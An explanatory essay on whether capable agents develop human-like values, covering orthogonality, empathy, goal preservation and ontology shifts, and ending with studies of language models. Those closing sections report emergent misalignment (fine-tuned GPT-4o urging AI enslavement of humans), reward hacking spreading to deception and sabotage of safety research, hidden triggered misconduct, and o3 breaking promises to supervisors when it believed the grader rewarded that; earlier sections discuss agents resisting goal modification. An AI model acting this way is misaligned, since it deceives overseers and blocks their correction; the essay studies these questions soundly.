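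Soares grants that each of his specific stories is implausible. His argument relies on the general point that small differences in how a mind works can have large effects, which makes it unlikely that an AI would develop the *human form* of kindness by itself. One commenter suggested that "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural", because kindness has appeared often in nature.

It is less clear how closely an AI's kindness would have to match ours for people to do well under it. Paul Christiano has argued that an AI could plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. If an agent controlled a galaxy, sparing the Earth might take so few of its resources that even a slight concern for people would be enough. But it would have to care about roughly the right things, since people who love pugs have still bred them to have faces so flat that many struggle to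 breathe.

### Empathy as a side effect of learning

Soares suspects that people feel one another's pain because the brain models other people with the same machinery it uses to model itself. An AI with a different architecture might never develop this kind of empathy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge starts from a similar idea but is more hopeful. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that a certain kind of learning system develops basic empathy by default, so empathy didn't have to evolve for its social benefits.

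A brain has to judge many situations it has never experienced, so it learns a *reward model*, which predicts how good or bad a situation will be from the brain's internal description of it. An efficient world model describes similar things in similar ways. Keeping unrelated concepts of one's own burnt hand and someone else's would take about twice the memory and experience. So the descriptions of "I burn my hand" and "you burn your hand" overlap, and a reward model that has learned that the first is bad will tend to rate the second as bad too. This gives the agent some motive to prevent another's pain, even if its rewards are entirely selfish.

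This applies only to agents that have to *learn* which situations are good. A paperclip agent that can calculate the number of paperclips in any imagined future has no reward model that could make this mistake. Millidge says the same of AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal planner, which could simulate a person's distress perfectly and feel nothing about it.

Millidge predicts that empathy should be widespread among mammals and birds because they share this arrangement, and it does seem to be common. Rats that watch another rat get electric shocks become more sensitive to pain themselves, and rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat. Dolphins and elephants look after injured, unrelated companions. However, mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups, so evolution could have favoured empathy in them anyway. The animal evidence fits Millidge's theory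 but doesn't easily distinguish it from the theory that empathy evolved because it was useful.

A more serious problem came up in the comments. Suppose an agent gets a reward when it eats chocolate, and at first also expects one when it sees someone else eat it. When that reward doesn't arrive, the agent should correct its prediction, just as the agent in the previous section learned that keys were worthless once the chests were gone. Ordinary learning should therefore remove this kind of empathy, yet adults still have it.

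Millidge answered that people do lose a good deal of empathy with age and repeated exposure. Where it lasts, he thinks the brain may turn the empathy signal into a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. But something has to determine whom the brain treats as a friend. In humans, evolution and culture do this, and they can also turn empathy off. Millidge cites a study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents whose brains at first responded with empathy to both groups and then suppressed the response to the other side.

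*Against empathy-by-default*, a 2024 reply to Millidge, questions the first step as well. It argues that brains easily attach different feelings to somewhat similar things. For example, people can love feta and dislike tofu, and one's own pain differs from another person's in more important ways than feta differs from tofu.

Even when a feeling carries over from one agent to another, it may carry over in the wrong form. As another commenter pointed out, an agent that models your love of chocolate might conclude that chocolate is good for *it* to have. If chocolate is scarce, that leads to conflict. Empathy requires the agent to want *you* to have the chocolate.

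Whether any of this would happen in an AI depends partly on how similarly it represented itself and people. Training on human writing might make the two representations more alike, while running as many copies in a data centre might make them less so. Millidge presents the effect as a starting point that designers could strengthen, and agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove it. Designers don't yet know how to strengthen it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which takes human social instincts as a possible model for AI, describes finding code that would produce good social motives as an unsolved problem.

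### Would competition favour minds we could live with?

Competition might weed out the worst minds, so that no single learning mechanism has to produce good values. A commenter argued this in reply to Yudkowsky's claim that an AI might lack boredom. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was picturing an AI that gains power too quickly to have rivals. Where many intelligent minds compete, the commenter argued, they keep changing the world for one another, and any mind that stops learning falls behind. The commenter concluded that nobody need fear a world run by paperclip makers as long as competition continued.

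The commenter supported this by comparing animals. Spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem untroubled by monotony, while parrots, dogs, cats and humans suffer from it. The first group mostly have small brains, short lives, many offspring and a narrow range of habitats. Such species can adapt through natural selection. Animals that live long in changing surroundings have to adapt by learning, and these are the ones that get bored.

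The pattern is suggestive, but the commenter classed many animals as unbored because they move little, and a still animal may just be saving energy. Octopuses also fit the pattern badly. They are molluscs, which the commenter put in the unbored group, and most live only a year or two and lay many eggs, yet they explore and even play with objects. This supports the idea that curiosity evolved more than once, but it counts against the proposed explanation of when it evolves.

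The commenter also claimed that intelligence never disappears from a line of animals once it has evolved, but evolution can at least reduce it. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca without large predators and evolved a much smaller brain than its mainland relatives. The example also shows how much the argument relies on continued competition. Competitors usually want to win, and an AI that won decisively would no longer have rivals to keep it learning. The commenter's advice was to "ensure continued competition", but somebody would have to enforce that against the strongest competitors.

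Even if competition continues, it selects agents by what they do, so a paperclip maximiser that learns only to make paperclips could be as hard to beat as an agent that loves learning.

Whether an AI benefits from being kind depends on whether others return the kindness. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth that grows at the same rate, but one gives away 5% of its wealth each year to people who can do nothing for it. After 50 years, it has about 8% as much as the other. If the recipients or anyone watching repaid the generosity with trade and protection, the generous AI might end up wealthier. Competition rewards kindness towards those who can return it, as in the repeated game.

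The commenter finally estimated that values people don't find repugnant would be much more common among minds that evolved in competition and could dominate humanity than among value systems that people might write down and fix in a machine. This could be true even if the shares were 1% and 0.01%, so it doesn't show that most evolved minds would be tolerable. Evolution has also produced male lions that kill their rivals' cubs, and wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive.

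Hall expected AIs left to themselves to evolve consciences in the long run, but only after many AI societies had destroyed themselves by fighting. He wanted people to build consciences in from the start instead. He later hoped that honest AIs would seek one another out and leave the cheats behind, but he saw that they might also refuse to deal with humans if humans turned out to be less honest. The AIs could then be scrupulously fair to each other while people, with little to offer and no way to enforce an agreement, gained nothing.

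## Do final goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent?

The paperclip agent might stop wanting paperclips as it becomes more intelligent, even though neither trade nor competition gave it a reason to. People who learn a lot often come to want different things than they did as children, and an agent far more intelligent than any person might change in the same way. The usual reply is that the agent would foresee the change and prevent it.

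### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips a day and expects to run for 100 days. Someone offers it a free modification that will make it want to make cakes instead, starting tomorrow. If it accepts, it will make only today's 10 paperclips. If it refuses, it will make 1,000. The agent chooses by counting paperclips, so it refuses. Its future self would be satisfied with the cakes, but that doesn't affect the choice, because cakes don't count toward its present goal.

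For this reason, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists keeping one's goals among the things that agents with many different goals would do. The argument in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* assumes that the agent cares only about maximising its utility function and is intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. The argument therefore covers only changes the agent foresees.

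It also depends on what the agent adds up. Let $U_0$ be its present goal, $U_t$ the goal it will have on day $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world that day. The agent that refuses the cakes maximises the first of these sums:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U_t(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent that scored each day by whatever goal it had on that day would want to switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to achieve, such as wanting the sun to rise. An agent that cared only about today's output would make 10 paperclips either way, so it would have no preference about whether its goal changed. An agent keeps its goal because it cares now about what happens later, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will care.

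A short planning horizon can also put part of a goal at risk. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, but plans only as far as tomorrow. If killing wouldn't help it make more paperclips tomorrow, it loses nothing by dropping the second half of its goal today.

Goal preservation would protect human-like values in an agent that already had them. In an agent that wants only paperclips, it keeps them out.

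### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational to the extent that they adopt suitable means to their ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has.

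Their critics discuss the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational.

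A critic argued in *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online discussion of the paper, that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that when an agent abandons a goal, the failure to achieve it comes only after the agent has stopped having the goal. The critic responds that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take a necessary means to its goal, whether or not it has failed yet.

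The philosopher John Broome's version of the rule, which appears in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, supports the critic up to a point. Under this rule, roughly, if you intend an end now, and believe now that it requires some means that won't come about unless you intend it, you must intend that means now. On the first day, Marian meets all these conditions, so she must intend to keep her goal. But the rule forbids only intending the end without intending the means, so she could also satisfy it by giving up the end at once. If she stops having the goal at the instant she decides to drop it, she never breaks the rule.

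This dispute is about whether Marian deserves criticism, and it has little bearing on what an AI would do. An agent that chooses actions by counting future paperclips will refuse the cake modification whether or not accepting it would be irrational. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and says the paper does not predict that AIs will change their goals.

People also disagree about what a goal is. One participant, Seth Herd, argued that something an agent doesn't mind losing isn't a goal in the ordinary sense. Gandhi, for example, would have refused to become someone who wanted to commit murder. Southan thinks an AI could pursue something for its own sake in a shallower way, without caring whether it continues to do so. Such an AI might be safer, but another participant noted that attempts to describe one mathematically had so far failed.

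### Neither fixed nor convergent

An agent can guard its goal more easily if the goal is a separate part that stays the same while the rest of the agent improves. In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that minds don't separate so cleanly into goals and everything else. She rejects both strong orthogonality, which says an agent can become more intelligent without any pressure on its final goal, and what she calls the *diagonality thesis*, which says agents tend to converge on a single final goal as their intelligence increases. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that greater intelligence tends to change what agents want, but doesn't necessarily lead them all to want the same thing.

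Taylor models this with logical induction, an algorithm that estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true before anyone has proved or disproved them. Some of these statements can never be proved or disproved, and two versions of the algorithm can end up with different probabilities for them. But each version keeps adjusting those probabilities to fit its other estimates, and it is hard to know in advance which statements these are. The algorithm therefore has no obvious separate set of opinions that further thinking leaves unchanged.

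Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 20% chance of a flood and values paperclips equally whether or not it happens. Another thinks the chance is one in three but values paperclips half as much if there is a flood. The first agent weights flooded and dry outcomes at 0.2 and 0.8, and the second weights them at 1/6 and 2/3. Both ratios are 1 to 4, so the agents rank every plan in the same order. Taylor infers that if thinking changes an agent's beliefs, we shouldn't expect its goals to stay the same. Taylor concedes that this is one of the weaker arguments, because an agent might still have an internal component that stays fixed.

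Defenders of strong orthogonality reply that the thesis has always been only about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. That may be right, but developers train today's AI systems without that understanding, so Taylor could still be right about what is likely even if wrong about what is possible. Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off", or nearly diagonal, but admits it is unclear what that number measures. A reader pointed out that if superintelligences can end up with different values, which ones they have still matters a great deal.

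### What counts as a paperclip in physics?

An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things in terms of which an agent describes the world and states its goals. The paperclip agent starts with an ontology of wires, boxes and trucks. As it learns more physics, it may come to describe the world in terms of quantum fields, and the equations for those don't mention wires. To keep using its old goal, it needs a translation $\varphi$ that turns each new description $x$ into an old one:

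$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = U_{\text{old}}(\varphi(x))$$

Researchers at MIRI have proposed ways to find such translations. Taylor has looked at the problem for some time and doubts that it has a satisfactory solution.

In ordinary cases, the translation is easy. Physicists know that chairs are mostly empty space, and they still sit on them. As Wentworth argued about trees, even a very capable agent needs summaries, and "bent piece of steel wire" is a good one. The translation is harder in cases the agent has never had to classify. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count as paperclips, and whether clips still count if they are 20 nanometres long, exist only in a simulation, or could never be used because no paper is left.

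Suppose the agent considers two translations. It could define paperclips by *shape*, as pieces of steel bent into the usual loops, or by *use*, as only those looped pieces that could hold real sheets of paper together. Every clip its first factory produced fits both definitions, so its experience gives it no reason to prefer either.

Different definitions of a paperclip lead to very different plans. An agent that counts clips by shape could turn the steel from one ordinary 3-centimetre clip into about $3 \times 10^{18}$ clips with the same proportions, each 20 nanometres long. An agent that counts by use gains nothing from these, because they can't hold paper. If a clip also needs a realistic chance of being used, the agent has a reason to keep some paper and some people around, and Petersen notes that such an agent would be much less threatening.

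Counting the clips is also a problem. A one-gram clip contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, and it would still be a clip if any one of them were missing. It therefore contains about $10^{22}$ overlapping collections of atoms that each have the right shape. An agent that reasons about atoms needs a rule against counting these collections as separate clips, which nobody in the factory needed.

All of these translations are consistent with physics, so physics can't determine which one the agent should use. The agent's present goal can't fully settle the question either, because it doesn't cover these cases. The choice will depend on the agent's training, how it happens to store concepts, and its later thinking. So Taylor is right that an agent's goal could change in an important way without the agent deciding to change it. But all these translations lead to some kind of paperclip. If the agent decides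 what counts as a paperclip by how it is used, people matter only as users of paperclips. None of the translations gives the agent a reason to value friendship or fairness.

The same difficulty arises with human values. Learning physics can make people wonder whether anyone has free will, and therefore what they meant by valuing free choices. An AI that started with a good copy of human values would also have to reinterpret "freedom" and "person" as its understanding of the world changed, and might do so in ways few people would accept.

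### Noticing that two things are alike

Taylor also argues that intelligent agents notice *symmetries*, cases where things they had valued differently are alike in every way that seems to matter, and adjust their values accordingly. For example, some people think an exact copy of them would be someone else because it would contain different atoms. But according to physics, swapping two atoms of the same kind changes nothing. Someone who accepts this may find it hard to say why the original atoms mattered.

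Another example starts from the view that torturing one person is worse than any number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. If that is right, some harm on the scale from a speck to torture must be worse than any number of *slightly* milder harms. A plausible place for this jump is hard to find, so some people give up their original view.

Taylor doesn't defend these conclusions, but observes that people who have thought more about the questions are more likely to accept them. This is only weak evidence that thinking changed their views, because they often read the same authors and may have started out with unusual views.

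Noticing that two things are similar also changes an agent's values only if the agent objects to treating similar things differently. The paperclip agent may see that staples hold paper just as well as paperclips do. But if its goal defines paperclips by their shape, this gives it no reason to make staples.

An agent has a practical reason to make its preferences consistent. Suppose it prefers steel clips to brass, brass to plastic, and plastic to steel, and will pay a little for each improvement. If it starts with a plastic clip, it will pay to swap it for brass, then for steel, and then for plastic again, leaving it with the same kind of clip and less money. It can prevent this by reversing any one of the three preferences. Its favourite material will then be steel, brass or plastic, depending on which preference it reverses, so the need for consistency doesn't determine what the agent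 will end up wanting.

### Petersen's route to ethics

Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goal. Petersen tries to show how that reflection would lead it towards ethics. He starts from borderline cases of what counts as a paperclip. Nobody can program every detail of a goal like making paperclips in advance, so the agent has to learn the rest. But it is hard to see how any agent could learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything.

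Petersen solves this by having the agent use *coherence* as its standard, meaning how well its goals, plans and beliefs fit together. The agent would have to revise a goal that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres long, for instance. Coherence can guide reasoning, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people revise their final goals in a similar way. For example, when Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, readers think he has improved, not just changed.

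A coherent plan also needs the cooperation of the agent's future selves. Petersen uses an example that Sharon Street developed from one by Derek Parfit. Hortense doesn't care about pain she will feel on any future Tuesday. To save on anaesthetic, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday, but she knows she will want to cancel that day. She might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen takes this conflict as a sign that Hortense's goals are incoherent.

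Software can copy and divide itself, so an AI may find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks it would come to see itself as part of a chain of agents with a shared purpose, extending back to its human designers. An AI told to make paperclips would then learn that its designers wanted *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the agent would eventually try to make its goals cohere with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

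The weakest step in the argument is the one from an agent's successors back to its designers. An agent has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they can carry out its plans or ruin them. Its designers may no longer be able to do either. Their intentions are good evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but that matters only to an agent that wants to make what they meant. An agent can also favour its own copies over strangers even if there is no sharp line between the two.

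Petersen concedes that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering might be perfectly coherent. He also allows that his argument may not apply to a simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible from an exact alloy in an exact shape. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Does competition favour intelligence as a goal?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which a writer called lumpenspace posted on LessWrong in 2026, predicts a much less friendly outcome. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that selection leads agents to want things like self-preservation and resources for their own sake, not just as means to other goals. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but doubts that such an agent would survive competition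 with its goal intact.

The paperclip agent has to translate its goal every time its ontology changes, resist modifications that would make it more adaptable, and stay committed to paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training. All this uses resources that a rival could save by wanting intelligence for its own sake. Intelligence, unlike a claw, helps in every environment, so lumpenspace expects agents that pursue more intelligence to win. Another essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but eventually a small disturbance knocks it over.

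However, the paperclip agent doesn't have to make any paperclips while it has rivals. It can put its resources into research and growth, as they do, and make paperclips once it has won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protecting its goal uses up a millionth of its resources each year, and that it otherwise grows as fast as a rival that started with the same amount. After 1,000 years, it would still have 99.9% as much as the rival. If protecting the goal used up 1% a year instead, it would have about 0.004% as much. The argument depends on what share of its resources an agent must use to protect its goal, which nobody has measured.

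The pencil comparison assumes that small changes will eventually alter the goal. A program can prevent this by checking each copy of its goal against the original, but only if the goal is a separate component that the program can find, and Taylor doubts that it is.

Lumpenspace concedes that there is a strong objection, which is that an agent with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, might grow so quickly that it disables all its rivals before selection can act on it. Lumpenspace answers that staying in control forever would still require a great deal of intelligence. But the agent would need that intelligence only as a means, and it could go on wanting paperclips for their own sake.

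A commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. Ants are very successful, and if programs can copy themselves using almost no resources, swarms of simple ones might outcompete a few clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing to control the future, and that people could change their environment faster than the ants could adapt.

Lumpenspace says the essay's view would be undermined if, for example, agents with narrow goals regularly did better in complex environments than agents that optimise for intelligence. If the view is right, agents would still have to decide what counts as "more intelligence", since there are many ways to become more capable. They might also lose any human-like values they started with, because protecting those would use up resources too.

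### Can an agent with one goal find what matters?

Unlike lumpenspace, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks an intelligent agent needs many values at once. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he bases this on the *frame problem*, which is that an agent can't examine everything that might be relevant to its decisions. He estimates that a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in $30^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, different ways. The real world has far more possibilities. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its precautions affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but leads to rust.

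Animals cope with the many possibilities they face because evolution has given them mechanisms that direct them towards what matters. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Heylighen calls these mechanisms *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting harmful behaviour before it kills the animal. They don't combine into a single score. Fear and hunger can pull an animal in different directions, and which one it follows depends on the situation. Heylighen concludes that intelligence can't work without many values of this kind, and that an agent guided only by a single utility function would be overwhelmed by the possibilities.

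AlphaZero is a good counterexample because its only final goal is to win, yet its learned estimates let it play extremely well without examining $4 \times 10^{88}$ games. Heylighen says that an agent searching for a good solution needs local estimates of whether it is heading in the right direction. A value function $V$ provides these estimates, which can all be instrumental. Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, so he doesn't distinguish between needing many *final* values and needing many estimates of what serves a single final value.

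Heylighen could reply that chess has fixed rules, whereas no value function could cover everything that might happen in the real world. But people's instincts don't cover everything either, and people still achieve a great deal. An agent with one goal doesn't have to find the best plan or remove every obstacle. Humans have driven many species to extinction without anticipating every obstacle.

He also argues that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because it has learned from human writing which plans are sensible. If so, the restraint comes from the model's training data, and an agent trained only on steel production might lack it.

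### Rich values that are not human

Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence requires many values, those values need not be human ones. The smell of rotting meat repels people and attracts vultures because the two species eat different things. An agent that runs a steel business from a data centre might develop thousands of preferences about voltage, invoices and patents. These might conflict in ways as complicated as any person's preferences do, without the agent ever developing anything like loneliness or love.

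Reflection doesn't necessarily make values more human. In 1871, Charles Darwin suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If bees with this belief became intelligent enough to study ethics, they might adopt a more accurate biological concept of a brother, notice that brothers in other hives are no different from their own, and remove the contradictions from their moral code. They could end up with a more coherent and general duty to kill brothers. They might instead decide that the killing was wrong because brothers suffer, but only if they already cared about suffering or had some other value that led them to care about it.

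## What do today's AI models show?

Many of today's language models are patient, inquisitive and quick to object to cruelty. But developers build these models in several stages, and only one resembles the paperclip agent's pursuit of its goal, so these traits don't show that a capable agent would come to have human-like values just by pursuing its goals.

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, nearly all of it written by people. Developers also train it to be a helpful and honest assistant by having it imitate good answers and by rewarding answers that people prefer. Many also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. If a model refuses to cheat a customer, it may have learned this from novels or from developers' rewards, so the refusal doesn't show what goal pursuit does by itself.

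A clean experiment would train a very capable agent to pursue some goal in a world full of people, with no human writing to learn from and no reward for kindness. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but its environment contained no people. The nearest available test compares a language model at different points during heavy reinforcement learning on tasks, and a few recent studies have done roughly this.

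### Is it easier to have values than to fake them?

In a 2015 essay on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted that an AI raised among people would very probably take on their values and act on them. He called this the *value learning thesis*. The prediction is limited to a system that has little computing power beyond what its tasks require, and that grows from below human intelligence to roughly human level while people consistently teach it human values in real situations.

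Yudkowsky had argued that human values are so complex that an arbitrary agent would not share them. Goertzel thought this complexity also makes them hard to fake. Lies soon get complicated, and people who move to a foreign culture often end up adopting its customs sincerely. For a learner with limited resources, having the values would be simpler than faking them.

The thesis is about values that people teach, so even if it is true, it gives no reason to expect human values in an agent that nobody taught. It may also overestimate the work involved in faking. An agent whose goal is to get good marks can learn what honesty is, then be honest whenever it expects honesty to earn a good mark. The only extra work is judging what will earn a good mark in each case. Goertzel set aside systems that learn purely by reinforcement because he considered them too inefficient to learn human values. Developers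 have since applied a lot of reinforcement learning to models that had already learned a great deal about people.

### Do language models have preferences of their own?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what language models value by making them choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these and asked which they would prefer, repeating each question with the options in both orders. They then looked for a utility function that could reproduce the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The chance $P$ that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their averages, measured against their combined spread $s$:

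$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

If a model's answers were random, no utility function would fit them, and a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, with $x$ preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. For the largest models, less than 1% of triples formed a cycle. As models got larger, the fit improved steadily, and the team could predict the utilities more accurately from the models' internal activity.

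One of their tests, on means and ends, used twenty small scenarios, each with two starting situations that led to two possible endings with different probabilities. The larger a model was, the more closely its ratings of the starting situations matched a value function $V$ calculated from the endings. When the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, the match disappeared. So large models seem to rate a means by what it leads to, at least when they answer questions.

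Some of the preferences looked human. Larger models discounted future money roughly as people do, and they disliked outcomes that would give them coercive power. Other preferences looked much less human. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and to treat one Japanese life as worth about ten American ones. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show models resisting such changes.

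The exchange rates between lives came from fitting a curve for each country, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their $b$s. This formula can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 0.2, $\Delta b$ is 0.46, and the square root in the formula for $P$ is 1. The model picks the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, but the exchange rate is ten to one. The rate is this high partly because the model's choices hardly depend on how many people are saved.

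Critics found that the rates also depended on how the question was asked. When one critic repeated the experiment with a reworded question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions were much weaker. When other researchers let GPT-4o answer that two outcomes were equally good, it consistently valued lives equally across countries. One of the original team said that rates moved much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering. GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate therefore describes how it answers one form of the question without reasoning first, and is poor evidence of a settled value.

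The finding that models' choices are coherent has held up better, but it is less clear how those choices relate to the rest of a model's behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Judges who couldn't see the offer compared the entries. Entries written for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat those written for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

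The rankings that nobody had intended made no detectable difference to how well the models worked. The models could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the better entry 77% of the time. But the result doesn't prove that they were indifferent to the outcomes, because a conscientious translator might also do equally good work for every client. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, but developers had probably trained them to oppose those causes.

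### Bored by Roman numerals

Choices are better evidence of preferences when the chooser has to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, models could do a task or do twice as much of it, such as converting 20 numbers into Roman numerals or converting 40. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work than for writing metaphors or crossword clues of similar total length. The difference was larger in more capable models.

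This looks like human boredom, and Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't explain it, since developers want models that will do tedious work. But the tedious tasks all had right answers and the creative ones didn't, so a model that had learned to avoid mistakes might convert fewer numerals without writing fewer metaphors. The models may also have learned the behavior from human writing, which is full of complaints about repetitive work.

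The models had other preferences in common. When they were given free time to write about anything, another model labelled 84% of their essays "contemplative", and the essays were often about memory or attention. They preferred questions that invited this kind of writing to almost any question a real person had asked. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, although a helpful and honest assistant should be willing to answer them. Wang and colleagues had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't tell which stage these preferences came from. They also didn't test people on the same tasks.

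A model's own preferences are also separate from its ability to represent someone else's. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, even approximately. An assistant that used such answers to choose a flight might therefore serve its customer badly, even if its own preferences were coherent.

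### How one bad habit can spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet when the team asked the new model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The team called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

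The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not turn hostile. The hostility apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it. An assistant that hides flaws from a trusting user is malicious, and the first model seems to have generalised from that.

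The training examples taught the model nothing new about right and wrong, and they probably didn't erase what the model had already learned. A model that could no longer tell right from wrong would presumably give bad advice only by accident. This model gave bad advice far too often for that, and giving it that often requires some knowledge of what good advice would be. The same knowledge of human values can guide helpful or harmful conduct, and a fairly small amount of training can shift a model from one towards the other.

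Later work supports this picture. Researchers at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity in such models that correspond to a "toxic persona", a type of character from the human writing the models were trained on. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers worse, weakening it made them better, and training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. So the change seems to have been more like taking up a different role than acquiring a deeply rooted new final value.

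Emergent misalignment can also start with the pursuit of a goal. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. It went on to deceive people and sabotage safety research in other settings. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the spread, even though the model cheated as much as before. (Jan Dubiński and colleagues have since found that such remedies can leave bad conduct in place, hidden until something in the context triggers it.)

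Here, a habit that was useful for one goal did spread to other behavior. But it seems to have spread through associations in human writing, where a character who cheats in one place usually cheats in others. An agent that had never read about people might treat editing a test file as just another way to pass, with no connection to lying. The same mechanism offers some hope for language models, because rewarding honesty in one kind of task might make them more honest in general.

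### Before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on tasks needs a *grader*, a process that scores the model's work automatically. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intended. To distinguish the two, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, changed what models believed about the grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

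Researchers had access to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how an AI behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then got a coding task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

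| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

o3's beliefs about the grader mattered much more as training went on, when they should have mattered less if it had been coming to want honesty for its own sake. The late snapshot was also more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so someone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had improved its character. The paperclip agent likewise tells its suppliers the truth whenever lying is likely to lose it more than it gains.

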